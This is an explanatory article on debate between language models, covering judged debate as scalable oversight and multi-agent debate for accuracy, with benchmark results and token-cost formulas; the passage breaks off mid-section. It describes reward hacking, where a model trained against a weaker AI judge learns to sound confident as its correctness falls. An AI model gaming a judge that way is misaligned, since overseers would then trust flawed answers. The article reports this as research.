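# Debate between language models: better answers, oversight by a weaker judge, and the cost of all-to-all discussion

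## What is debate between language models, and what is it for?

Debate between language models is a way of answering a question, or checking an answer, by having several copies of a model exchange arguments. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. The idea of debate has two origins with different aims. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge pick the winner, so that people could supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted better answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, they had several copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

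In judged debate, which descends from the 2018 proposal, models argue before a human or machine judge, usually weaker than they are, who decides which answer or claim to accept. Multi-agent debate, which dates from 2023, has no outside judge. Each agent is a running copy of the model with its own answer, and the agents usually settle the result by vote.

### Why copies of one model disagree

Voting and discussion are useful only because a model often gives different answers to the same question. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. If the software always picks the most probable token, the text is much the same on every run. Commonly, the software instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a second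 run can diverge after a few words and reach a different answer. Du and colleagues found that copies of a single model tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain about the question.

Tokens are also the usual measure of how much computation a method uses, since a model does work for every token it reads or writes. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing such methods fairly, therefore adds up input and output tokens over every call to the model. If an agent reads two other agents' answers, the tokens in those answers count toward its total, even though it wrote neither. A comparison has a matched budget if both methods may use the same number of tokens, and many disputes about debate are over whether a comparison had one.

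Models do better on problems with several steps if they write the steps out. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* with a car park that has 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. A model can reply "5", or it can write that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5. The longer reply is a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a large model will write one if the prompt includes a few worked examples. The technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and it has been standard since. In a debate, a chain of thought also lets another agent inspect the working as well as the answer.

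Majority voting runs a model several times on the same question and takes the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues, who called this self-consistency, ran Google's PaLM-540B model 40 times on each question. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no extra training and no contact between the runs. Probability explains part of the gain. If a question has two plausible answers and each independent run has a 60% chance of giving the right one, the majority of three runs is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The probability rises to 0.683 with five runs and about 0.98 with 101. Voting can still select the right answer when most runs are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right on only 30% of runs, which is enough if its wrong answers are spread over many values.

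The same arithmetic can make a wrong answer more likely. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over three runs returns it 64.8% of the time, and more runs raise that figure further. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters, so it works poorly for essays, which rarely match.

A vote counts only the agents' final answers, whereas discussion also lets agents read each other's working. An agent with a wrong answer might find its mistake by reading another's solution, and a single agent with the right answer might persuade the rest. Agents with the right answer might also be persuaded to adopt a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes a system as communicating if even one run of the model can read what another run wrote, whether or not it uses what it reads. In a vote, no run reads another's output.

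Most of the experiments use a handful of standard tests.

- GSM8K, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, consists of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps; a bright middle-school pupil should manage all of them.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
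- MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more reasoning and, as *MMLU-Pro* (2024) explains, ten options per question where MMLU has four.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search does not easily answer. Skilled non-experts got 34% right with over half an hour online, and experts 65%, by the figures in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Its hardest 198 questions form GPQA Diamond.

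The best models now score high on many of these tests. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model, from late 2024, scored 91.8% on MMLU, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard is 95.45%, and the leaderboard no longer takes new models because scores have saturated. A model that misses about one question in twenty leaves debate little to correct, so a gain measured on a 2023 model may not carry over to a current one on the same test.

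### One question, run both ways

In an example from Du and colleagues, two agents were asked how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent wrote x for the number of rubies, overlooked the sentence that determines x, and reached 225 by trial and error. The other subtracted 35 from 175 to get 140 rubies, doubled that to get 280 emeralds, and added everything up to get the correct total, 595. Each agent then read the other's solution. The first accepted the 140 rubies but counted 245 emeralds and changed its answer to 560, while the second stayed at 595. After one more exchange, both answered 595.

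Suppose the same problem goes to a judged debate, like those on much harder mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). One model proposes a solution, say the one that ends in 560. A critic, the debater who assesses or attacks the proposal, replies that twice 140 is 280, so 245 emeralds cannot be right. A weaker model then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether 560 is correct. This judge might not have solved the problem alone, but with the critique it only has to check one multiplication.

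If the judge rejects 560, the debate has done its job, although nobody in it has produced the number 595. A multi-agent debate that finished on 560 would simply have failed. Conversely, a proposer might offer 595 and a glib critic might talk the judge out of it; the answer was right all along, and yet the judged debate has failed. (In Irving and colleagues' original version each debater states an answer and the judge picks a winner, but there too the verdict is what counts.)

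Multi-agent debate is therefore measured by the accuracy of the final answer, which anyone with an answer key can compute, while judged debate is measured by how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Plain accuracy can mislead about the judge's ability. If a proposer is right on 90 questions out of 100 and the judge accepts every answer, the judge's verdicts are 90% accurate even though it catches none of the 10 wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this problem with a score called macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the score combines precision P (the share of such verdicts that are true) with recall R (the share of such answers that the judge catches) as 2PR/(P + R), and then averages the two results. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.95 on the correct answers, 0 on the incorrect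 ones, and 0.47 overall.

A score also needs a baseline. The usual one is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In the treasure problem, the judge would hear the case for 560 and no reply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also checks the judge's opinion before the debate starts. This seems to me the more basic control, because a judge who already knew the answer will score well after any debate.

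### Oversight, AI judges and reward hacking

Debate may end without a right answer, but it is studied as a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger system. Irving and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task by how a person can teach them to a machine. A person can demonstrate the first kind. They cannot perform the second, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when a machine does it well. With the third, seeing the finished answer is not enough to judge it, because it may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. Debate is meant for this third kind, and it relies on the hypothesis that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

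The supervisor's verdicts matter most during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a score for it, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can do the scoring when there is an answer key. Summaries of long documents and open-ended research have no such key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight separate votes on each solution and used the share in favour as the reward, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75.

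Training of this kind favours whatever the judge rates highly, and the judge makes mistakes. If it tends to accept confident solutions, the model in training will learn to sound confident, whether or not it is correct. Learning to score well with the judge without doing the task better is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a single model to write maths solutions for a weaker judge. The reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. They could tell that the rising reward was not progress because the problems had known answers, which they kept out of the training and used only for measurement.

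Accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one. A judge that rejects a good answer only withholds a reward, as Elasky and colleagues point out, but one that accepts a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A critic is meant to make the judge accept fewer bad answers. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the critic receives the share of the votes that the proposer loses (0.25 in the example above), so it has an incentive to find flaws the judge would miss. It has the same incentive to invent flaws, which is why debate can also fail through reward hacking.

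### Two practices under one name

Du and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal as the work most similar to their own and note that, unlike in their method, humans assess the debates. Later papers distinguish the two less consistently. Elasky and colleagues separate judged debate from multi-agent methods, and *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) calls the two "distinct but related". But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses "multi-agent debate" for both, and *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists a well-known experiment on judged debate, by Khan and colleagues, among the multi-agent systems.

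The papers cannot be sorted by whether they use a judge either, so it is safer to sort them by what they measured. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies, found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate, and counted a judge in 38.4% of the approaches. Many of those judges produce a final answer after the agents finish talking. They need not be weaker than the debaters, and the experimenters typically grade that answer.

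This confusion leads people to misread the evidence. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, presents debate as a form of scalable oversight in which a human judge chooses between arguments, and then cites Du and colleagues' results as a demonstration that debate works. But those experiments had no judge. They measured whether agents gave better answers after reading one another's, and would not have helped a person unable to solve the problems decide which answers to trust. It would be just as easy to misread Elasky and colleagues' results as evidence that discussion improves answers. Their critics helped some weak judges reject wrong solutions, but did not propose solutions themselves.

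## How does the LLM-Debate protocol work, and what did its first tests show?

The LLM-Debate protocol, which Du and colleagues tested in 2023, uses only separate chatbot conversations and a program that copies text between them. It needs no training and no access to the inside of a model. With N agents and T rounds, it works as follows.

1. Put the question to each agent in its own conversation. Each writes out a solution and a final answer (round 1).
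2. Paste the full solutions of the other N − 1 agents into each agent's conversation and ask for an updated answer (round 2).
3. Repeat step 2 with the latest solutions until T rounds are complete.
4. Return the most common of the N answers from the last round.

Let q be the question, M(·) the model's reply to a text, and a(i, t) agent i's answer in round t. In the first round, a(i, 1) = M(q). In every later round, a(i, t) = M(h, {a(j, t−1) : j ≠ i}, u), where h is agent i's conversation so far and u is the instruction to update its answer. A debate with N agents and T rounds takes N × T calls to the model.

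In the code that Du and colleagues released, all agents revise using the answers from the previous round. In round 2, the third agent therefore reads the first agent's round 1 answer, even though the first agent has already revised it. Each agent also keeps its whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. If answers tie in the final vote, the program returns the tied answer that comes first in the list, so when three agents end with three different answers, it returns the first agent's. The code counts the independent answers as round 1, so in most of the published results, which come from three agents and two rounds, each agent read the others' work once.

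### Stubborn and agreeable agents

The wording of the instruction u affects how long agents go on disagreeing. Du and colleagues compared two prompts that both present the other agents' solutions. The one they called the short prompt then asks for a new response "based off the opinion of other agents", while the long prompt offers those opinions "as additional advice". The names refer to the length of the resulting debates, since the prompts themselves are about equally long.

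An agent that treats a peer's solution as advice is more likely to keep its own. After three rounds on GSM8K, agreement among the agents was 96.1% with the short prompt and 92.3% with the long one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with 99.7% and 97.0%. Agents given the long prompt converged more slowly, but the answer they settled on was right more often. In the 2023 preprint, Du and colleagues wrote that such prompts make the models more "stubborn". The long prompt may improve accuracy because a lone agent with the right answer holds out longer, which gives the others another chance to read its solution. The experiments measured only agreement and accuracy, so they did not test this explanation.

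Agents tended to agree with each other, and Du and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They tested a small Llama model from Meta with and without that training. On GSM8K, agreement after debate was 51.3% for the raw model and 62.7% for the assistant. On MMLU, it was 74.3% for the raw model and 100% for the assistant. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy here, since debates between copies of the assistant reached the right answer on only 47.7% of MMLU questions.

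### The treasure problem, line by line

The treasure-chest problem shows how an agent changes its answer, and how hard it can be to tell why. The second agent had the correct total, 595, from the start. The first agent got 225. It let x be the number of rubies and wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), subtracting 35 from the rubies when the problem subtracts it from the diamonds. That made the total 175 + x + 2(x − 35) = 3x + 105, and after trying a few values, the agent chose x = 40 for no good reason.

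In round 2 the first agent compared the two solutions, went back to the question and corrected part of its answer, confirming that 175 − 35 = 140. But it repeated a version of its old mistake by counting the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245, which gave a total of 560. In round 3 it wrote that it agreed with the agent who had found 595, and gave that number with no calculation. It may have seen its error by then, or it may simply have deferred to the other agent.

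Du and colleagues also include a debate in which the agents moved from a correct answer to a wrong one. In the problem, Courtney reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. One agent solved 1.2x = 48 and correctly answered 40. The other subtracted 20% from 48, got 38.4 and rounded it to 38. After one exchange, the first agent switched to 38 and explained why 40 had been a mistake, and neither agent changed its answer again. The same readiness to accept a peer's working had led to the correct answer in the treasure problem.

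### Scores on six tests

The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the results are dated. The model got a third of short arithmetic problems wrong.

Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer, with self-reflection (one agent checks its own answer once) and with a majority vote. The arithmetic questions were expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. The school maths questions came from GSM8K and the exam questions from MMLU. In one chess test, the model had to name a square to which a given piece could legally move. In the other, it chose White's fourteenth move in a real game, and the chess program Stockfish scored the resulting position. The table gives the figures from the version published in 2024, which are percentages except in the last row.

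| Test | Single answer | Self-reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |
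| Chess move quality (Stockfish score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |

Debate came first on all six tasks, but much of its lead over a single answer comes from having several answers to choose from. On GSM8K, voting without any discussion gained four points, and debate gained four more. On arithmetic, voting accounts for 8 points of debate's 14.8-point gain. Self-reflection was unreliable, and on MMLU it lowered the model's score by six points.

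Majority voting doesn't work for biographies because no two are alike. Du and colleagues asked the agents for short biographies of computer scientists and had ChatGPT check each one against a list of facts from Wikipedia. A human review of 100 of these checks found 93 correct. In the released code, ChatGPT can answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each fact, and the score leaves out the uncertain answers. Agents tended to drop claims on which they disagreed. If they delete a wrong date, a "no" can become "uncertain", which raises the score even though the biography contains no more correct facts. The reader would still be better off without the wrong date, but part of the gain may come from omitting claims rather than getting more of them right.

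Agents changed their answers most easily on facts the model was unsure of. Asked where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born, one agent answered Spain and another Cuba. Both then settled on Cuba, which was correct, and both cited "further research", although neither could have done any. When all the agents started with the same answer, it was very difficult to persuade one of them to change it. Du and colleagues therefore suggested that ease of persuasion might measure how confident a model is in a fact.

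### More agents, more rounds, other prompts

In Du and colleagues' preprint, accuracy on arithmetic rose with each agent added to a two-round debate. With three agents, accuracy rose with each round up to the fourth, and further rounds gave about the same result.

Debate seems to have worked best on arithmetic. Going from three agents to ten raised the arithmetic score from 81.8% to 96.0% and the GSM8K score from 85.0% to 89.0%, while the MMLU score stayed at 71%. This makes sense if debate mainly corrects slips. An agent can easily spot a slip in a sum once another has written the correct line, but a model that does not know an anatomy fact gains little from other copies that do not know it either.

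The agents' reasoning mattered more than their final answers. When agents saw only one another's final answers, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic, from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU. The MMLU accuracy was then lower than with voting and no better than with a single answer.

With many agents, the pasted solutions become long and take a lot of compute to process, so Du and colleagues tried giving each agent a single summary of the other agents' solutions. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.0% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU, and it also rose on arithmetic. MMLU accuracy reached 74.2% when the agents were told to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Rewording the prompts changed little. In a very small trial on 20 GSM8K problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Google's Bard alone solved 11, and the two solved 17 when they debated.

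Most of these differences amount to two or three questions in a hundred, so they show only that the method tolerates such changes. The results with other models are stronger evidence. GPT-4 scored 88.0% on MMLU after debate and 84.0% by vote. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, debate scored 56.0% and the vote 45.0%, slightly worse than a single answer. The Llama assistant also did better with debate than with a vote on all three tests that Du and colleagues gave it, although it started from low scores. Its arithmetic score, for example, rose from 11.0% to 13.3%.

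### Can agents who all begin wrong end right?

Du and colleagues found many cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer but the group still finished on the right one. A vote on the agents' first answers could not have done this, because a vote can only return an answer that somebody gave.

In one of them, two agents had to work out 29 + 28 × 15 + 8 − 2 × 27. Both correctly reached 395, with only 8 left to add, but then one answered 441 and the other 447. After reading each other's working, both answered 403, which is correct. Neither can have copied the right answer, because nobody had given it. But each agent might have corrected its mistake just by rechecking its own working.

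An agent can also reach the right answer during a debate and then abandon it. In a problem about an order for 400 toys, four workers together make 200 in a ten-hour shift and the order ends 20 short, so the fifth worker must have made 180, or 18 an hour. The two agents first answered 22 and 2. One of them reached 18 in round 2, but both answered 3.6 in round 3.

Du and colleagues give no count of either kind of case. To establish the claim, one would measure how often the final answer is right on questions that no agent got right in round 1. One would then have the same agents revise the same first answers alone, and measure the rate again. Only the difference between the two rates is due to reading other agents' answers. One would also need to count the questions that started right and ended wrong. The test would need many questions, because the vote failed on only 19 of the 100 GSM8K questions,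 and at least one agent may have been right on some of those.

The closest comparison in the original experiments is a group of agents that each checked their own answer before a vote. They scored 76.0% on arithmetic, 80.0% on GSM8K and 65.0% on MMLU, four to six points below debate. That favours debate, but the averages include questions that at least one agent got right from the start.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured several of the missing quantities on small open models. Their recovery rate is the probability that an agent with a wrong answer has the right one a round later, and their vulnerability rate is the probability of the reverse. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more awkward numbers, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery rate of 18.8% and a vulnerability rate of 6.9%. Recovery includes agents who had a correct peer to copy, so it does not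 isolate the cases where every agent was wrong. Oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer, comes closer to isolating them. If a debate's final accuracy exceeded its first-round oracle accuracy, some questions must have gone from all wrong to right.

In their comparison with agents who revised alone, however, debate did worse. Ten Qwen agents scored 58.8% on GSM-Hard when they debated and 61.0% when each saw only its own earlier answers. Debate can also entrench an early mistake. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of Qwen and Llama agents whose first majority was wrong ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time. Without communication, the figures were 54% and 43%. These results don't rule out the cases that Du and colleagues saw, but they make them look like exceptions.

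### Small samples and an uncertain baseline

Du and colleagues used 100 questions for most tasks. The released code shows that the ± figures are one standard error, so a 95% range extends about twice as far on each side. On GSM8K, that range is roughly 78% to 92% for debate and 73% to 89% for the vote. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.5² + 3.9²) = 5.2 points, which is larger than the difference. Both methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but Du and colleagues did not publish one.

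They repeated the GSM8K test on two more samples. Debate scored 81% and 84%, and the vote scored 76% both times. Over all three samples, debate answered 250 of 300 questions correctly and the vote 233. That lead is about 1.8 standard errors by the same rough method. Debate also came first on every other test. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that debate helps in this set-up, but a weak basis for estimating how much.

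Debate's arithmetic score doesn't match the test set of 100 random sums that Du and colleagues describe. A score of 81.8% is not possible on 100 sums, and a standard error of 2.3 points would require about 280. The single agent's 67.0 ± 4.7 does fit 100 sums, so debate may have been run on a larger set.

It is also unclear how many answers went into the vote. A debate with three agents and two rounds makes six calls to the model, so a fair vote needs at least six answers. The preprint by Du and colleagues does not give the number, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, took it to be three. The published version uses six answers, to match the computation used in debate. The vote's arithmetic score rises from 69.0% in the preprint to 75.0% in the published version, which cuts debate's lead from 12.8 points to 6.8. Its GSM8K score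 is 81.0% in both. The code from Du and colleagues also leaves it unclear how many calls each GSM8K debate made. The script that runs the debates specifies two rounds, but the script that scores them opens a file whose name indicates three, which would mean nine calls.

The best answer to this objection in the published version is a comparison between ten debaters over two rounds, or 20 calls, and a vote among 50 answers. Debate scored higher despite using fewer calls, by 96.0% to 92.0% on arithmetic, 89.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K and 71.0% to 67.0% on MMLU. However, the number of calls doesn't fully measure the computation used, because each debater also had to read nine other solutions. The samples were again small.

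Huang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem on GSM8K by running the same model with the same prompts on all 1,319 test questions. Three agents scored 83.2% after one round of reading one another's answers, while a vote among six answers scored 85.3%. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the vote's lead could be partly luck, but the result is hard to reconcile with a four-point lead for debate.

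## What does it cost when every agent reads every other agent?

The compute needed for all-to-all debate rises faster than the compute needed for a vote, which grows in proportion to the number of answers. A debate with K agents (N in the account of LLM-Debate above) and T rounds makes only KT calls to the model, but in each round after the first, every agent also reads the other K − 1 answers. Five agents read 5 × 4 = 20 answers in such a round and ten agents read 90, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the reading.

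### The token formula

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses the cost of a debate as a number of independent answers, which shows how large a vote the same tokens would buy. Let p be the number of tokens in the question and instructions, and ℓ the number in a typical answer. One independent answer costs p + ℓ tokens. The debate pays that for each of its KT calls, and in each of the T − 1 later rounds its agents also read K(K − 1) answers of length ℓ. The total is

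KT(p + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens.

Dividing by p + ℓ gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, with r = ℓ/(p + ℓ).

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. It is close to 1 when the question is short and the working is long.

Suppose the question and each answer are 200 tokens long, so that r = 0.5. Five agents use 2,000 tokens in round 1. In each later round, every agent reads the question and four answers (1,000 tokens) and writes 200 tokens, so the group uses 6,000. Three rounds use 14,000 tokens, as many as 35 independent answers, even though the debate takes only 15 calls. With ten agents, three rounds use as many tokens as 120 independent answers.

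In practice, r can be higher. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) reports an average of 128 tokens per GSM8K question and a median of 264 per Qwen2.5-7B solution. These figures put r at about 0.67, which makes the five-agent debate equivalent to about 42 answers.

### When agents reread the whole history

The formula assumes that agents read only the latest answers. Many debates keep the earlier rounds in view as well, and since a model has no memory between calls, the software has to send the whole conversation again each time. If every agent rereads all K answers (its own included) from every earlier round, the cost becomes

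KT + K²T(T − 1)r/2.

The factor T(T − 1)/2 arises because agents reread one earlier round in round 2, two in round 3, and so on. With r = 0.5, the total for five agents over three rounds is now 52.5 answers, and it grows much faster with extra rounds. Over five rounds, the total is 65 answers if the agents read only the latest round and 150 if they reread everything.

This second formula applies to the code from Du and colleagues, because each agent keeps its whole conversation. That weakens two of their comparisons between debate and voting. Three agents debating for two rounds used the equivalent of 6 + 9r answers, or 10.5 at r = 0.5, while the competing vote used six. Ten agents debating for two rounds used the equivalent of 20 + 100r answers, or 70 at r = 0.5, while the competing vote used 50. The larger vote had at least as many tokens as the debate only if r was 0.3 or less.

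### Do measured costs fit?

*GroupDebate* (2024) reports token counts for the same March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Going from one agent to eight over four rounds multiplied the tokens by 36 on GSM8K, 44 on arithmetic and 49 on MMLU. If tokens grew in proportion to the number of agents, the increase would have been eightfold. The full-history formula predicts a factor of 32 if r = 0.5 and about 42 as r approaches 1, so its predictions are roughly right but somewhat low.

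The debates in *GroupDebate* also used model calls that the formula omits. Before each later round, one extra call per agent summarised the other agents' answers. The summary shortens what the agent reads, but each summarising call still takes K − 1 answers as input, so the squared term remains.

With four agents, going from one round to four also multiplied token use by 17 on GSM8K, 19 on MMLU and 29 on arithmetic. The formula gives 16 at r = 0.5 and 28 at r = 1. Arithmetic questions are a single line, so r is plausibly near 1 there. On MATH, five agents used 21,609 tokens over three rounds and 40,223 over four. With six agents, the input exceeded the model's limit, so there was no result.

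A test on newer models also supports the full-history formula. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran 23 small open models in debates of three agents and three rounds, and compared each debate with a vote among nine answers. The debates generated only 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes but used 3.4 times as many in total. If the agents had read only the latest round, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.3. The full-history formula gives 3.4 when r = 0.8, which is consistent with later rounds processing a growing transcript.

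Almost all the extra tokens therefore come from reading. In debates run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-7B agents read 15,089 tokens per problem and wrote 2,312. Across their models and tests, debating agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that revised alone, but wrote about the same amount. Sparse and grouped debate are meant to reduce this reading.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran five copies of Llama 3.1 8B for three rounds on MMLU-Pro and logged 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent answers would use. That count looks too low. In each of the ten calls after the first round, a model read four replies averaging 421 tokens each. That should take about 16,800 input tokens in total, but the log has only 13,250 for the whole debate. According to the paper, counts can omit text the server has already stored, so the true total was probably higher.

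### What a token count leaves out

Providers usually charge less for input than for output, because a model can process a long input in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time. This makes debate relatively cheaper, because most of its tokens are input. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the highest ratio that Nguyen and colleagues tried, the five-agent debate in the example costs as much as 23 independent answers instead of 35.

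With caching, a provider can store its work on text it has already processed and charge less when a later call starts with the same text. Each round of debate is added to the end of an agent's conversation, so caching removes much of the cost of rereading old rounds. It also lowers the cost of a vote, since all the answers start from the same question. If cached text were free for both, the five-agent debate would cost as much as 55 independent answers, because each new answer would still be uncached text for the four agents who read it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends reporting the raw token counts next to any discounted figure.

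Debate is also slow. Agents in a vote can all answer at once, but a debate cannot start a new round until the slowest agent has finished the previous one. If each reply has a 10% chance of being slow, a round with five agents has a 41% chance of including at least one slow reply, and a three-round debate faces that risk in every round. Ferreira and colleagues found that their debates took 1.6 times as long as the votes.

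Long transcripts can also make the answers worse. A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one call, and Ferreira and colleagues found that some of their transcripts had overflowed it without any error message. Fixing this raised debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it. Older debate experiments that did not check for overflow may therefore have understated how well debate works.

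Even a transcript that fits in the context window might distract the model from the question. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the question's position matters by moving it from before the other agents' answers to after them. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. The test could not show whether the answers themselves misled the agents.

### Thinking or reading

Nguyen and colleagues studied a harsher constraint, in which reading and reasoning share one fixed allowance. Suppose an agent has a window of W tokens. The question takes q of them, each of the other agents' answers takes m, and fixed overhead takes c. In a group of K, the agent then has

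g = W − q − (K − 1)m − c

tokens left for its own reasoning, and every additional agent takes away another m.

To find out how much this matters, they cut single agents off at various lengths and measured accuracy. The results follow an S-shaped curve: with too little room the agent never reaches an answer, and beyond a certain point more room adds nothing. They fitted the curve

accuracy = a × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ),

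where a is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which accuracy reaches half of a, and κ sets how steep the rise is. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9, which is very steep.

With a window of 2,000 tokens and the values they used, m = 320 and c = 64, each agent in a group of five has 528 tokens for reasoning, and the curve predicts 87% accuracy. Adding a sixth agent reduces each agent's room for reasoning to 208 tokens and its predicted accuracy to 17%.

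In the theory, having more votes counters this loss, but each added vote helps less than the one before because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between agents' errors, K agents are worth K/(1 + ρ(K − 1)) independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.35 for this model and test, so even a very large group is worth fewer than three independent agents. The group reaches its best size when another vote would add less than the extra reading takes away.

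They estimated that point from single agents' answers, without running any debates. Across five models and four tests, the group sizes they chose were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best size in hindsight. A single agent did at least as well as a group in 47% of 980 combinations of model, test, window and group size.

These results depend on tight token budgets. The main experiments used context windows of 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, far below what current models accept, and models with at most 12 billion parameters that wrote short solutions. On GSM8K, debate and voting with Qwen were already about equally accurate at 6,000 tokens. If reading does not reduce the room for reasoning, the theory no longer predicts a collapse, and the largest available group is best under it. The theory is most useful to someone who has set a firm cap on total tokens, or whose model needs thousands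 of tokens to reason through each problem.

### What a fair comparison has to state

No single number covers all of these costs. The table compares the five-agent, three-round debate from the first example with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

| Cost | Debate | Vote among 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Tokens read | 11,000 | 7,000 |
| Tokens written | 3,000 | 7,000 |
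| Price in input tokens, if output costs four times as much | 23,000 | 35,000 |
| Calls to the model | 15 | 35 |
| Independent answers | 5 | 35 |
| Steps that must happen in sequence | 3 | 1 |

With equal token budgets, debate costs less than the vote at these prices but takes longer to produce an answer. Matching the two on price would therefore be more favorable to debate, and matching them on time would be more favorable to the vote.

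Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to report six quantities for both methods: total tokens, tokens spent on hidden reasoning, money, delay, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools such as a program that tests code. Researchers should also report the number of model calls and mark missing figures as missing instead of entering zero. Before seeing any results, they should declare which of these quantities they intend to match.

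Debate and voting often don't need exactly equal amounts of the declared resource for a useful comparison. An experiment can show that debate beats voting only if the vote had at least as much of that resource as the debate. Finding a vote that did just as well as the debate and used no more of the resource is enough to show that debate has no advantage.

Finding a good debate set-up also adds to the cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a researcher who tries 20 set-ups, none of them truly better than the baseline, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen set-up appeared to beat the baseline 24.6% of the time on the questions used to choose it, compared with 2.0% on new questions. The search also raised total spending to 5.8 times the cost of the final test.

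## Can fewer links or fewer rounds do as well?

Each agent could read fewer of the other agents' answers, or the debate could end sooner, to reduce the amount of reading. Researchers have tried both, and accuracy mostly held up, but many of the tests had too few questions to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

### Density and the ring

Researchers draw a debate as a graph, with a dot for each agent and a line between any two agents that read each other's answers. The density of the graph is the share of possible lines that it contains. K agents form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a graph with E lines has density

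D = 2E / (K(K − 1)).

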